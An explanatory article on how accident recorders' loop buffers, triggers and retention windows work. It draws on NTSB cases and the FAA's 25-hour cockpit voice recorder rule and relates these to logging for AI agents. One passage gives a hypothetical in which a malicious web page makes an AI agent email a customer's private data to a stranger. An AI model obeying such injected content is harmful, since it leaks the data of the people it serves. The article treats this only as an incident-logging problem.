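# Loop buffers, triggers and retention windows in accident recorders, and what they imply for recording AI agents

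## What does an accident recorder keep, and what does it discard?

An accident recorder stores data about a machine in use so that investigators can later work out how an accident happened. Aircraft, ships, trains and cars carry them. Because a recorder's memory is finite, its designers have to decide how far back the memory should reach, what should trigger the device to save a record, and when it can discard old data. Companies that run AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf) have to make the same decisions about their logs. Designers made nearly opposite choices for the cockpit voice recorder in an airliner and the event data recorder in a car.

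### Continuous and triggered recording

A cockpit voice recorder (CVR) is a crash-protected recorder of cockpit sound and radio traffic. One of its microphones usually sits on the overhead panel between the two pilots and picks up their conversation as well as engine noise, stall warnings, the landing gear going down, and clicks and pops. Investigators use these sounds to work out, for example, engine speed or when a system failed. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), the recorder starts when the aircraft powers up and runs until the aircraft powers down or somebody deactivates it. It records continuously, without anyone choosing which moments to keep. Once the memory is full, new sound replaces the oldest, so a CVR holds only the most recent two hours of sound under the older US requirement,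 or 25 hours under the new one.

An event data recorder (EDR) is a function in a car, usually inside the controller that fires the airbags. It stores only readings such as speed, accelerator position and whether the driver was braking, with no sound or pictures. A small temporary memory holds the last few seconds of these readings, and on an ordinary drive they are not saved anywhere else. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, requires the owner's manual to state that the EDR records no data in normal driving (*Event Data Recorders*, 2023).

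A trigger is a condition that makes a recorder permanently save data it would otherwise discard. In a car, the trigger is a sudden enough change of velocity, or the deployment of an airbag or similar restraint. An event data recorder (EDR) may therefore contain nothing after ten years of careful driving, while a cockpit voice recorder (CVR) may well contain hours of sound from a flight on which nothing happened.

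### How a loop buffer works

Both devices use a loop buffer, a fixed-size memory in which the newest data replace the oldest. For example, a recorder with four slots, each holding one minute of sound, fills them in order during the first four minutes. In the fifth minute, it returns to slot 1 and writes minute 5 over minute 1. The table shows which minute each slot contains as the recording continues.

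| At the end of minute | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Minutes lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | none |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 1 to 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 1 to 5 |

Minute *n* goes into slot ((*n* − 1) mod 4) + 1, where "mod 4" means the remainder after division by 4. This scheme takes little computation because the recorder never has to search for something to delete. Once the memory is full, the next slot always contains the oldest minute, and the recorder overwrites it regardless of its content. If the pilots discussed a failing engine in minute 2 and said nothing in minutes 3 to 6, the silence of minute 6 replaces the discussion.

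Erasing old data by recording new data in their place is called overwriting, and the retention window is how far back a record reaches before its oldest part disappears. In the example the window is four minutes. For any loop buffer with a steady flow of data,

retention window = memory size ÷ data rate.

A memory of 720 megabytes that records 0.1 megabytes per second has a window of 7,200 seconds, or two hours. A designer who wants four hours can double the memory or halve the rate, for instance by recording fewer channels or compressing the sound. Specifications that the NTSB (the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents) reviewed in 2004 give 25 hours for an airliner's flight data recorder, which stores instrument readings, but only 30 minutes or two hours for its cockpit voice recorder (CVR). Part of the reason is probably that readings taken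 a few times a second need far less room than four channels of sound.

The formula gives a constant window only if the data rate is constant. A microphone produces raw data at about the same rate whether or not anyone is talking, but a program writes more to its log when it does more. A log buffer of fixed size therefore covers the least time when the program is busiest. A program that keeps repeating a failed step can be very busy, so its window can be very short.

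### When the record of an event survives

The detection delay is the time between an event and the moment when somebody, or some program, recognises that its record should be saved. After that it still takes some time to stop the recorder or copy its contents. The event is still in the buffer if

detection delay + time to stop or copy < retention window.

The retention window counts only the time the recorder is running. The NTSB's *Extended Duration Cockpit Voice Recorders* (2018) notes that most CVRs run whenever the aircraft's electrical system is on. Half an hour of maintenance with the power on therefore uses up half an hour of the window, while a night on the ground without power uses none of it.

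In a hypothetical case, something goes wrong at 14:00 on a flight with a two-hour CVR. The aircraft lands, and the crew cuts the power at 15:05, after 65 more minutes of recording. Another crew powers up at 07:00 the next morning. If an engineer hears of the event and stops the recorder at 07:30, the recording of it survives, because the recorder has run for only 95 minutes since the event, although more than seventeen hours have passed. At 07:55 the recorder reaches two hours of running time since the event and starts to overwrite it. An engineer who arrives at 08:10 finds sound from that morning's taxi-out and the end of the previous day's flight, but none from 14:00.

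Investigators generally want more than the instant of failure. They want the lead-up: what the crew noticed, what they said about it, what they tried. To preserve a lead-up of a given length, that length has to fit into the window as well:

lead-up + detection delay + time to stop or copy ≤ retention window.

The engineer who stopped the recorder at 07:30 saved 25 minutes of sound from before the event. If the trouble had begun an hour before 14:00, the recording would have missed the start of the trouble but otherwise looked complete.

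A severe crash usually stops a cockpit voice recorder before it can record over the accident, because the crash cuts the electrical power. The audio is already in a memory that keeps its contents without power. Some newer recorders have a battery and can go on recording after the aircraft's electrical system fails, so they could overwrite the accident if nothing else stopped them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires an automatic means of stopping the recorder, and of disabling any erasure function, within 10 minutes after crash impact. Even a recorder with a two-hour window would lose only a small part of its audio in that time.

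Lesser events have no such safeguard, because the aircraft still works and the recorder keeps running until the pilots or somebody else stops it. NTSB investigators found that people often act late because neither the crew nor the air traffic controllers realize at the time how serious the event was. In some cases the aircraft had flown for more than 25 hours before the investigators learned what had happened, so even the longest window now required would have been too short. The loop design therefore protects evidence less reliably when the seriousness of an event isn't immediately obvious.

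An EDR needs a window of only seconds because a program detects the crash. The program compares the measured change in velocity with a fixed value, the trigger threshold. This takes a fraction of a second, so the designer can use almost the whole buffer for the lead-up to the crash. Engineers call the data already in the buffer when the trigger fires "pre-trigger data". The EDR then adds measurements of the crash itself, so one saved record covers both the approach and the impact.

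Saving data is more delicate in an event data recorder (EDR) than in a cockpit voice recorder (CVR). According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), the EDR reserves a buffer the size of one record in random access memory, which loses its contents when the power fails. At the end of the event, the EDR transfers the data to a permanent memory chip. Since the crash may well have cut off the car's battery, one or more capacitors, which store a small electric charge, must supply enough energy for the entire transfer.

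A power cut stops a CVR but leaves its recording intact, whereas in an EDR it would erase the buffer if the capacitors ran out before the EDR finished saving it. A car's crash record therefore includes a yes-or-no entry for whether the EDR finished writing the file. Capacitors also limit how much pre-trigger data a car can save. When NHTSA decided to lengthen the pre-crash record, manufacturers replied that they would need more backup power and more permanent memory. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) discusses this objection.

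### Recording, saving and keeping

Designing a recorder involves three decisions that people often confuse: what to record, what to save, and how long to keep what the recorder has saved. In everyday language, "the car recorded it" can mean that a reading entered the buffer or that it reached permanent memory. NHTSA uses "capture" for holding data in the temporary buffer and "record" for saving them in permanent memory, so an EDR captures data continuously but rarely records any.

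Designers first choose which signals to record by deciding which microphones or sensors to connect and how often to sample them. A signal they leave out can't be recovered later. The second decision is which moments to keep. The designer of a cockpit voice recorder (CVR) doesn't select moments, so what survives depends on when the recorder stops. In an event data recorder (EDR), a trigger selects them using criteria that engineers and regulators set long before the crash. NHTSA defines an "event" as an occurrence that reaches the trigger threshold or deploys a restraint such as an airbag. A collision that does neither is not an event under this definition, even if it injures someone.

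The third decision is whether a saved record can be overwritten when memory is needed for something else. Under NHTSA's rule, an EDR must lock the record of an airbag deployment, which means marking it so that later events cannot overwrite it. If a new event occurs without an airbag deployment and the EDR has no empty memory left, the manufacturer may choose whether the EDR overwrites an earlier record in which no airbag deployed or leaves the new event unrecorded.

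If a recorder overwrites old events, a kerb bump hard enough to trigger it can erase the record of a real collision from the week before. If it never overwrites them, earlier bumps can fill the memory and prevent it from recording a later collision. A more sensitive trigger makes either problem more likely because it fills the memory sooner.

For aircraft, the third decision falls mainly to people rather than the device. After certain serious accidents, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the operator to keep the recorded information for at least 60 days. This requirement covers only what is still on the recorder, so it can't preserve sound that the loop has already overwritten.

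Evidence can be lost in three ways. If the window is too short, new data overwrite the relevant data before anyone stops the recorder or copies its data. If the trigger never fires, the relevant data pass through the buffer and are never saved to permanent memory. Even after a record is saved, the device may reuse the space or the owner may delete the file. Extra memory helps a good deal with a short window, somewhat with the reuse of space, and not at all with an event that the trigger misses.

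### A failure without an impact

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as browsers, code interpreters and accounts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an agent's activity log as a record of the inputs and outputs of the agent and each of its components: the user's instructions, the web pages the agent read, the model's written reasoning, and the tool calls and their results. Suppose a malicious web page makes the agent email a customer's private data to a stranger. There is no jolt to measure and no power cut to stop the recording, and the tool call that sends the data has the same form as one that sends an ordinary invoice. The detection delay lasts until a person or another program recognises, from the log or from the harm, that something has gone wrong.

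## What is lost when a cockpit voice recorder overwrites?

A severe crash cuts power to the cockpit voice recorder (CVR) and stops the loop, so investigators can usually hear what the pilots said beforehand. They are more likely to lack the sound from an event that everybody survived, such as a near collision, a burst tyre or an engine fire that the crew puts out. After such an event the CVR keeps running, and it records taxiing, parking and the next flight over the sound of the event until somebody stops it, normally by pulling its circuit breaker.

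Overwriting therefore mainly erases recordings of events that did little damage. Investigators want those recordings too, because a near collision can expose the same mistakes as a collision before those mistakes kill anyone.

A power failure can also stop a recorder too early. Suppose an airliner loses both engines, and with them its electrical supply, and glides for four minutes before it hits the ground. A CVR without a battery stops when the supply fails, so it records nothing from those four minutes, when the pilots were deciding where to come down. A longer loop would not help, because the sound never reached the memory, but a backup battery would keep the recorder running.

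### Thirty-four overwritten recordings

In its 2018 report recommending 25-hour recorders, the NTSB listed 34 events since 2002 for which a CVR had overwritten the relevant sound. It divided them into two tables of 17. One covers events after which nobody stopped the recorder in time. The other covers flights that continued for so long after the event that the sound was overwritten before anybody could reasonably have stopped the recorder. In the row counts below, an "incident" is an occurrence short of an accident that affects, or could affect, safety.

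| | Nobody stopped the recorder in time | The rest of the flight was too long |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 17 | 17 |
| Accidents | 8 | 12 |
| Incidents | 9 | 5 |
| Turbulence in cruise | 2 | 11 |
| Length of recorder | two hours in all 17 | 30 minutes in one, unknown in 16 |

The NTSB names three causes of loss: people recognise late that an event was serious, they fail to switch the recorder off after landing, or the remaining flight exceeds the retention window. One of its tables covers only events with a long remaining flight. The other covers both late recognition and failure to switch off, and the NTSB doesn't say which applied to each event. It reports a delay in notification for only two of the 17 events, one of 46 hours and one of four days. The others include three engine fires, a tailpipe fire and a collision with a tow tractor. The crews must have noticed these, although they may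 not have realised that they had to report them.

The 34 losses in sixteen years can't be converted to a rate, because the NTSB doesn't say how many recordings survived. The count is probably also too low, because investigators sometimes don't ask for the CVR after an encounter with bad weather in cruise if they can tell from the length of the remaining flight that the sound has been overwritten. In 2017, flights of more than two hours made up about 56% of US block time (the time from pushback to the final stop at the gate).

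One recording that survived suggests what investigators lose when others are overwritten. In 2007, turbulence injured two flight attendants and a passenger. Investigators established from the CVR that the captain had warned of possible turbulence and switched on the seat-belt sign well beforehand, so they did not have to rely on anyone's memory of the warning.

### Northwest 188

On 21 October 2009 the pilots of a Northwest Airlines Airbus A320 were out of contact with air traffic control for about 1 hour 17 minutes, during which they flew past their destination, Minneapolis, at 37,000 feet. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, first published in March 2010, gives the times of events in central time. The aircraft left San Diego at about 16:59. At 18:57 the first officer acknowledged an instruction to change radio frequency and read the new one back correctly. Changing it required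 selecting the frequency with a dial and then pressing a button, and the NTSB thinks he probably started turning the dial but didn't complete the change. The captain had likely left for the lavatory at about that time, with a flight attendant in the cockpit as security rules required, so there was no second pilot to catch the mistake.

The controllers were changing shifts and took almost half an hour to notice. From 19:32 the airline's dispatchers sent text messages to the cockpit, which lit a notice on a screen but made no sound. At about 20:01 the aircraft reached the end of its programmed route and continued on the same heading. The pilots said they noticed nothing unusual until a flight attendant called to ask when they would arrive. By the time the first officer got on the radio at 20:12, air traffic managers were arranging for fighters to intercept the aircraft.

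Both pilots said that they had been awake and discussing a new crew-scheduling system with their laptops open. Investigators could not use the CVR to check this because it was an old 30-minute model, and its recording began on the final approach to Minneapolis. In the intelligible parts of the recording, the pilots talked about flying the aircraft and did not mention the lost contact.

Other records showed fairly well what the pilots had failed to do. The flight data recorder showed that nobody had pressed a transmit button for 75 minutes, and investigators rebuilt the flight in a simulator to see which warnings had been visible. The investigators had to rely on interviews to learn what the pilots were doing instead. The captain thought that the scheduling conversation had lasted about 15 minutes, which leaves about an hour of radio silence poorly explained. The NTSB named distraction by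 that conversation as part of the probable cause, but wrote in 2018 that without the recording it had been unable to determine the nature of the distraction, the events that led to it or why it went on for so long.

The 2018 report adds that a two-hour recorder would have made no difference, because the remaining flight lasted 2 hours 11 minutes. Whether that is true depends on when the 2 hours 11 minutes began. *A Boost for CVRs* (Werfelman, 2018), a Flight Safety Foundation article, counts them from when the pilots realised where they were. That would put the landing at about 22:23, nearly five and a half hours after take-off, but the NTSB describes a four-hour flight. Counting from the last radio call at 18:57 puts the landing at about 21:08, which fits the NTSB's description.

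The recorder also kept running at the gate, so a two-hour loop would have reached back to roughly 19:30. It would have missed the frequency change and the captain's absence but probably captured the last 40 minutes of the silence, including whatever the pilots were saying to each other when the flight attendant called. The NTSB's claim seems right about how the distraction began but too strong about the rest.

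### Air Canada 759

On the night of 7 July 2017, an Air Canada A320 with 140 people aboard approached San Francisco. The airport had closed one of two parallel runways at 23:00. The pilots expected to see both runways, mistook the open one for the closed one, and lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting to take off. At about 23:56 the aircraft passed over the first airliner, descended to about 60 feet, passed over the second and climbed away. The NTSB's *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018) includes a statement by the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, who thought only a few feet had prevented what might have been the worst accident in aviation history.

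The aircraft landed undamaged at its second attempt, and another crew took off in it for Montreal at 07:47 the next morning. Its CVR held only two hours of sound, so it had overwritten the near miss by about 09:47 at the latest. If the aircraft had hit the others, the power would probably have failed and the CVR would have kept the recording of the approach.

The captain first told his airline about the event at 16:08 on 8 July, sixteen hours after it happened. He later said that he had waited because he was very tired and it was very late. He telephoned the dispatch office and said that he had lined up with the wrong runway and gone around. The dispatcher found the report "innocuous", partly because it came so late. The captain also told a duty manager that he had lined up with a taxiway, and the airline let both pilots fly another aircraft home to Toronto. He said that he had filed a written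 report that day, but the airline's director of safety investigations received it only on 10 or 11 July. Company tablets could send such reports only when connected to Wi-Fi.

The control tower didn't raise the alarm either. The controller had seen the near miss, but at the end of his shift he logged it as a go-around and chose not to mark it as significant in the reporting software. Senior staff at Air Canada learned how close the aircraft had come only on the evening of 9 July, from an email that Canada's accident investigators sent at about 22:00 Eastern time. The airline told the pilots the next day, and they reacted with shock. They told investigators that they had seen no aircraft on the taxiway.

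The notification delay is 46 hours in the NTSB's list of overwritten recordings, but the times in the investigation report work out to about 43. The larger figure is probably a mistake from subtracting the clock times without converting 22:00 Eastern to 19:00 in San Francisco.

The flight data recorder on the same aircraft held about 108 hours of readings, including the incident flight. Investigators knew from it that the first officer had not tuned the radio beam that would have helped the pilots check their alignment with the runway. They couldn't determine whether distraction, workload or something else explained why he skipped that step, the captain didn't catch the omission, and neither pilot took in a printed notice of the runway closure. Neither could remember whether they had discussed the closure in their briefing before the approach. The captain believed he had begun the climb just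 as the first officer called for it, and a voice recording would have let investigators check.

Investigators still identified a probable cause and made seven recommendations, but without the recording they had much less evidence about why two pilots whom colleagues rated highly had made these mistakes.

### Alaska 1282 and the losses after 2018

The losses continued after the 2018 report. In a letter about the FAA's proposed 25-hour rule, the NTSB (2024) counts at least 14 further investigations hampered by overwritten recordings. Seven concern serious runway incursions in 2023, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person was on a runway when it should not have been. Six of those happened between 13 January and 27 February. The other seven investigations concern two hard landings, two losses of control in flight, an encounter with turbulence, an electrical malfunction and the decompression of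 Alaska Airlines flight 1282.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit opening, blew out of that aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX 9, shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The pilots turned back and landed. Unlike the near miss at San Francisco, this event was obviously serious to everyone aboard. Yet nobody pulled the recorder's circuit breaker, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported from a news conference by NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy. She said the recorder was "completely overwritten". ARY News quotes her as saying that the event was very chaotic and that the maintenance team went to get the recorder "right at about the two-hour mark".

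The NTSB wanted the sound to study conditions in the cockpit during the decompression. The cockpit door had opened, and the pilots had struggled to communicate with the cabin crew and air traffic control. The recording would also have shown which audible warnings had gone off. Flight data and interviews can supply part of this information, but microphones are especially good at recording noise and broken communication.

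The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* notes that the FAA's 2026 rule covers only newly built aircraft and leaves thousands of existing aircraft with two-hour recorders. Similar losses are likely to continue as long as those aircraft fly.

### Would a 25-hour loop have kept these recordings?

What is lost depends on when someone acts to save the recording and how long the recorder has been running by then. The table applies both window lengths to the three flights.

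| Flight | Who stops the recorder, and when | Two-hour loop | 25-hour loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest 188 | the crew or mechanics, soon after landing | keeps only the later part | keeps the whole flight |
| Air Canada 759 | the crew, on reaching the gate | keeps the approach | keeps the approach |
| Air Canada 759 | the airline, after the captain's call 16 hours later | has lost it | keeps the approach |
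| Air Canada 759 | the airline, after more than 41 hours of later recording | has lost it | has lost it |
| Alaska 1282 | mechanics, about two hours after the event | has lost it | keeps the event |

For Northwest 188, a 25-hour loop would have left about twenty hours of running time to spare. Because airline flights last less than 25 hours, a loop of that length would broadly have been enough for all 17 events that a recorder overwrote during the rest of the flight, provided that somebody stopped the recorder reasonably soon after landing.

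A 25-hour loop would have saved the recording of the Air Canada approach only if the airline had stopped the recorder in time. Less than 25 hours had passed when the captain telephoned, so the loop would certainly still have held the approach. Even if the aircraft had been powered continuously since the event, the pilots' preparations for landing would have stayed in memory until after midnight. That would have given the airline about eight hours to stop the recorder, provided somebody had understood from the call what had happened. But it was the email of 9 July that prompted Air Canada to look for data. The flight data recorder went on to store more than 41 hours from eight later flights, so a 25-hour loop running for that long would also have lost the approach.

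The NTSB concedes that even 25 hours would have been too short for some of the events in its list. In the case with the four-day delay, a loss of pitch control during take-off at Austin in 2013, a 25-hour loop would have kept the recording only if the aircraft had been powered for no more than about six hours a day. The NTSB therefore presents the longer window as an additional protection, to be used with procedures for stopping the recorder.

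### Why switching the recorder off kept failing

Those procedures go back to an accident in June 2002. The flight controls of a FedEx cargo aircraft malfunctioned on the approach to Subic Bay in the Philippines, and the crew diverted to Manila, where the tail struck the runway on landing. Werfelman recounts that the two-hour CVR ran for at least another 90 minutes, until the captain returned to the aircraft and told mechanics to pull the circuit breaker. By then the recorder had overwritten the malfunction and the landing. If the loop held a full two hours, it must have run for at least two hours after touchdown.

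In August 2002 the NTSB responded with recommendation A-02-24, in which it asked the FAA to require operators to add a step to an approved checklist for stopping the recorder as soon as a flight with a reportable event is over, and for keeping the recording safe whatever the aircraft does next. If it is unclear whether the event is reportable, the recording should be preserved first and the question settled afterwards. This order is sensible because an unnecessary stop does little harm, whereas the crew can't undo an erasure.

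In Notice N8400.48, the FAA advised air carriers, but did not require them, to add the checklist item and to have pilots tell maintenance staff when they had stopped a recorder, so that the data would not be lost on a later flight. On 6 October 2003 the NTSB accepted the notice as an adequate alternative for airlines and charter operators. Ten days later an aircraft ran off a taxiway at Tampa, and its CVR overwrote the recording of the event. The NTSB says there have been 14 such losses since 2003, but its table lists 15 after the date of acceptance, including Tampa.

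A crew will carry out the checklist item only if it believes it has had a reportable event. The rule about doubt helps pilots who are unsure, but the Air Canada captain apparently thought he had only made an embarrassing approach, and he went to bed. Air Canada's manual already required pilots to report a go-around or a serious navigation error "as soon as possible", but it didn't define the phrase. The airline's May 2018 revision defined it as promptly or as soon as time permits, which still leaves the judgment to a tired pilot. Landsberg wrote that the board could not say whether the delay had been deliberate. Some pilots will not want to preserve evidence of their own mistakes, so a procedure that relies on them to do so will sometimes fail. The records of AI agents raise a similar difficulty, since people may discover a failure long after the task has ended.

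The crew of Alaska 1282 knew that something serious had happened, but the time to pull the recorder's circuit breaker probably came at a bad moment, at the end of an emergency, when they had passengers to look after. Pulling the breaker does nothing for anyone's immediate safety, so it is easy to forget, and the recorder gives no warning before it overwrites the audio. Mechanics can pull the breaker if the crew forgets, but only if they reach the aircraft before the recording is overwritten.

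In half of the NTSB's 34 cases, the recorder had overwritten the relevant audio before the aircraft landed, so no post-landing checklist could have saved it. The crew could in principle stop the recorder in flight, soon after the event, but they would then have no recording of the rest of the flight. After an engine failure, the diversion and landing may matter as much as the failure, and only a longer retention window keeps both.

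The NTSB has since returned to the 2002 idea in its final report on the Alaska accident. *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* (NTSB, 2025) calls for 25-hour recorders and also identifies a need for effective operator procedures. It includes a new recommendation that the FAA require operators to put CVR guidance in their standard operating procedures. Such a requirement may well help crews like the one at Portland, who know they have had an accident. It would probably have done little at San Francisco, where the pilots said they had not seen the aircraft beneath them.

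## How is the length of the window chosen?

Two American regulators have lengthened recorders' windows for different reasons. In December 2024, NHTSA decided that a car should save 20 seconds of driving before a crash instead of 5, based on measurements of how long drivers' actions take to unfold before a crash. In February 2026, the FAA decided that newly built aircraft need a cockpit voice recorder that holds 25 hours instead of two. It reached that figure by adding how long a flight can last to how long people need afterwards to save the recording.

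### From 30 minutes to 25 hours

The first CVRs came into use in 1966 and kept 30 minutes of sound, according to the FAA. Most 30-minute recorders used magnetic tape, and the length of the window probably depended more on how much tape fit into a crash-protected box than on any theory of accidents. After an event that everybody survived, taxiing to the stand or getting the passengers out could fill much of the recording.

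A two-hour window gave crews and mechanics more time after landing to save the recording. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international aviation standards, made two hours the minimum for all cockpit voice recorders (CVRs) from 2016. On a long flight, though, the recording of an early event would still be overwritten before landing.

The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts aviation rules for the European Union, wanted the window to cover long flights too. Its *Amendment of requirements for flight recorders and underwater locating devices* (2013) proposed 15 hours for new aeroplanes weighing more than 27,000 kg, which includes most jet airliners. This allowed 14 hours for the flight and one hour to secure the recording afterwards. EASA had collected 38 cases of overwritten recordings, and none of those flights had lasted more than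 14 hours.

EASA also considered cheaper measures. It expected that better procedures for crews and operators would halve the number of overwritten recordings in the short term, and that two-hour recorders would help more. But it regarded a very long window as the only way to preserve the recording of an event more than two hours before the end of a flight. A long window would also make mistakes after a short flight less likely to destroy the recording, because the recorder would have to run for many more hours before it overwrote the event.

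Several commenters on the proposal objected that 15 hours might not cover the longest flights. EASA raised the figure to 20 hours in the opinion that followed, *Amendment of requirements for flight recorders and underwater locating devices* (2014). It conceded that the longest flights were a small share of the total. But the requirement would apply only to new aircraft, so its effects would last a long time, and EASA wanted a duration that would always capture the whole of the last flight. The change needed a third more memory, and EASA moved the starting date from 2019 to 2020. It left helicopters out because it knew of no helicopter whose CVR had overwritten the recording of an event.

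An EU regulation of 2015 and an ICAO standard of 2016 both set 25 hours instead of 20 for aircraft over 27,000 kg built from 2021. According to the NTSB, ICAO wanted to cover the longest flights, the activities before and after them, delays, and the time it takes to secure a recording. This is EASA's calculation with larger allowances. 25 may well also have been convenient, because the technical standard for CVRs already provided for a 25-hour model and airliners' flight data recorders already held 25 hours.

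For each window, the table shows how long the recorder can keep running after landing before it overwrites the sound of an event at take-off.

| Window | 90-minute flight | 14-hour flight | 18-hour flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | lost in flight | lost in flight | lost in flight |
| 2 hours | 30 minutes | lost in flight | lost in flight |
| 15 hours | 13.5 hours | 1 hour | lost in flight |
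| 20 hours | 18.5 hours | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| 25 hours | 23.5 hours | 11 hours | 7 hours |

ICAO's reasoning starts from the longest flight, but shorter flights leave more of the 25 hours to cover incidents that are reported late. On aircraft that mostly make short trips, almost all of the 25 hours serves this purpose. Some manufacturers missed this when they told the FAA that private and business aircraft don't need 25 hours because most of their trips are short. The FAA replied that it knew of incidents on the first leg of a journey that nobody reported until the aircraft had flown several more legs.

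A longer window also reduces the need to stop the recorder quickly, and stopping it costs money. An aircraft may not fly with both its flight recorders switched off, so an operator that preserves a recording must ground the aircraft or have a spare recorder ready. One large operator told EASA that it reported about three occurrences per aircraft per year, most of them minor. EASA therefore proposed requiring operators to secure the recorders only after accidents, serious incidents and any other incident that investigators name. After lesser events, the crew would only have to avoid erasing the recording. Even at €1,000 per aircraft, EASA estimated savings of €14.4 million a year, against a one-off cost of at most €8 million for writing the new procedures.

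For the same reason, EASA's revised design standards for large aeroplanes require a recorder to stop automatically within 10 minutes after a crash only if it holds less than 25 hours. A recorder with a 25-hour window can keep running long after a crash without overwriting the sound of the accident.

### The American rule and what it costs

The FAA's 2026 rule covers aircraft that already had to carry a CVR and sets three dates, depending on the aircraft's size and use. Congress set the first date in the FAA Reauthorization Act of May 2024, so that date passed more than eight months before the FAA finished the rule. The Act also sets a deadline for replacing recorders in existing airliners.

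| Aircraft | When they need a 25-hour CVR |
|---|---|
| Aircraft flown by scheduled airlines, and other transport aircraft with 30 or more passenger seats | if built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| Other aircraft of 27,000 kg or more, with 29 or fewer seats | if built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| Other aircraft below 27,000 kg | if built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airline aircraft, and existing transport aircraft with 30 or more seats | by 16 May 2030 |

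Manufacturers of smaller aircraft got more time because neither ICAO nor the EU had required 25-hour recorders from them, and they still had to certify the new recorders. In May 2026 the FAA (2026) had to correct a paragraph that used "or" instead of "and". Read literally, it would have moved the deadline for many small aircraft up to 2027.

The FAA found that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one, and that some models cost almost the same. It applied the highest difference to every new aircraft over 20 years and estimated a total cost of $69.7 million at a 7% discount rate, or about $6.6 million a year, and $103.7 million at 3%. These totals are probably too high, because many aircraft intended for international routes would have carried 25-hour recorders anyway. But they leave out any certification costs for manufacturers, which the FAA had no data to estimate.

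Benefits were harder to count because they were indirect: a longer recording might lead to a better recommendation, which might prevent an accident. The FAA did not estimate the probability of this happening. Instead, it calculated how many deaths the rule would have to prevent to match its cost. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at $13.7 million, so the FAA concluded that preventing five deaths at any time in the next 20 years would be enough.

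That comparison is too favourable to the rule, because the FAA discounts future costs but not future lives. At 7%, preventing a death in the twentieth year is worth about $3.5 million today, so the rule would have to prevent about twenty such deaths to match its cost. An airliner carries far more than twenty people, so the rule is still likely to be worth its price if it helps prevent a single large crash.

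The FAA gave two reasons for leaving existing aircraft out of its own rule. First, Congress had already ordered a retrofit, and the FAA took a clause in the same Act to mean that it should not widen its 2023 proposal. Second, it thought the cost needed more study. An operator that replaces a working recorder pays the full price of a new unit, about $25,000, rather than the difference in price between two models. Before discounting, equipment alone would cost about $582 million for the 23,273 existing aircraft that the FAA counted, compared with $151 million for the 30,363 aircraft that it expects manufacturers to build over 20 years.

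The NTSB and L3Harris, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, disputed the size of the existing fleet. The NTSB counted 13,500 aircraft, which at $25,000 each would reduce the bill to about $338 million, but it left out aircraft with six to nine passenger seats and cargo aircraft with none. L3Harris included only commercial aircraft and counted 8,243, which would reduce the bill to about $206 million. The FAA agreed that mechanics could swap the recorder in a modern aircraft during routine maintenance, but expected some older aircraft to need extra labour and parts.

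The argument about cost no longer affects the requirement for airliners. In its August 2026 notice to operators, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, the FAA explains that the 2030 deadline applies to them without any further rule. Two-hour recorders should therefore disappear from American airliners by then, but many existing business aircraft can keep theirs for as long as they fly.

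### The pilots' objections

The FAA received 114 submissions on its proposal, and 37 commenters worried about the privacy of flight crews. Pilots' unions and individual pilots feared that recordings would leak. Some expected employers to misread casual conversation, which would lead pilots to censor themselves. That could be dangerous, because pilots catch each other's mistakes by talking freely. Others feared discipline, lawsuits or prosecution.

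Most of these objections apply to a recording of any length, but three commenters objected that a longer window would also give investigators sound from earlier, unrelated flights. Twenty-five hours of running time on a short-haul aircraft can cover several days and several crews. EASA had foreseen this problem in 2013, and thought it had been theoretical while recordings were short but that a 15-hour recorder could make it real if a court released the whole recording.

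The FAA answered that its own regulations forbid it to use CVR recordings to impose civil penalties or to act against a pilot's certificate. It added that the existing protections cover recordings of any length and that nobody had reported the FAA misusing or leaking one. It judged that investigators' needs and the safety benefit outweighed the privacy concerns about recordings under its control.

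The FAA also admitted that it does not control or regulate what owners and operators do with a recording once they have the recorder back. It told pilots to take such concerns to the operators. The FAA's response addresses fears about the FAA fairly well, but it hardly addresses fears about employers, who own the recorders.

European rules restrict operators more. An operator may use a CVR recording for purposes other than an investigation only with the consent of all the crew members and maintenance staff concerned. EASA's 2014 opinion added a written procedure for handling the recording. ICAO amendments that took effect in 2019 also restrict recordings mainly to safety-related purposes, according to SKYbrary's *Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)*. A regulator can therefore lengthen the window and tighten the limits on use at the same time. The FAA lengthened the window but did not tighten the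 limits, because it considers operators' use of recordings outside its authority.

As another protection, European crews may erase the whole recording with a button after an uneventful flight. But a crew that hasn't realised something went wrong could erase evidence investigators need, in good faith. EASA advises crews who are in doubt to switch the recorder off instead, and notes that specialists can still recover erased sound from most modern models.

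### How 5 seconds became 20 in cars

NHTSA proposed an 8-second pre-crash record in 2004 but chose 5 seconds in 2006, after manufacturers and others commented. It considered 5 seconds useful for reconstructing a crash and feared that a longer record would overload the EDR's processor and lose all the data. In 2015 Congress told the agency to study how many seconds of data investigators need to find the cause of a crash, and then to write a rule based on the findings.

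NHTSA hired researchers at Virginia Tech for what became known as the EDR Duration Study. They chose to study rear-end crashes, intersection crashes and crashes in which a car leaves the road. Together these make up about 70% of passenger-vehicle crashes and take a relatively long time to develop.

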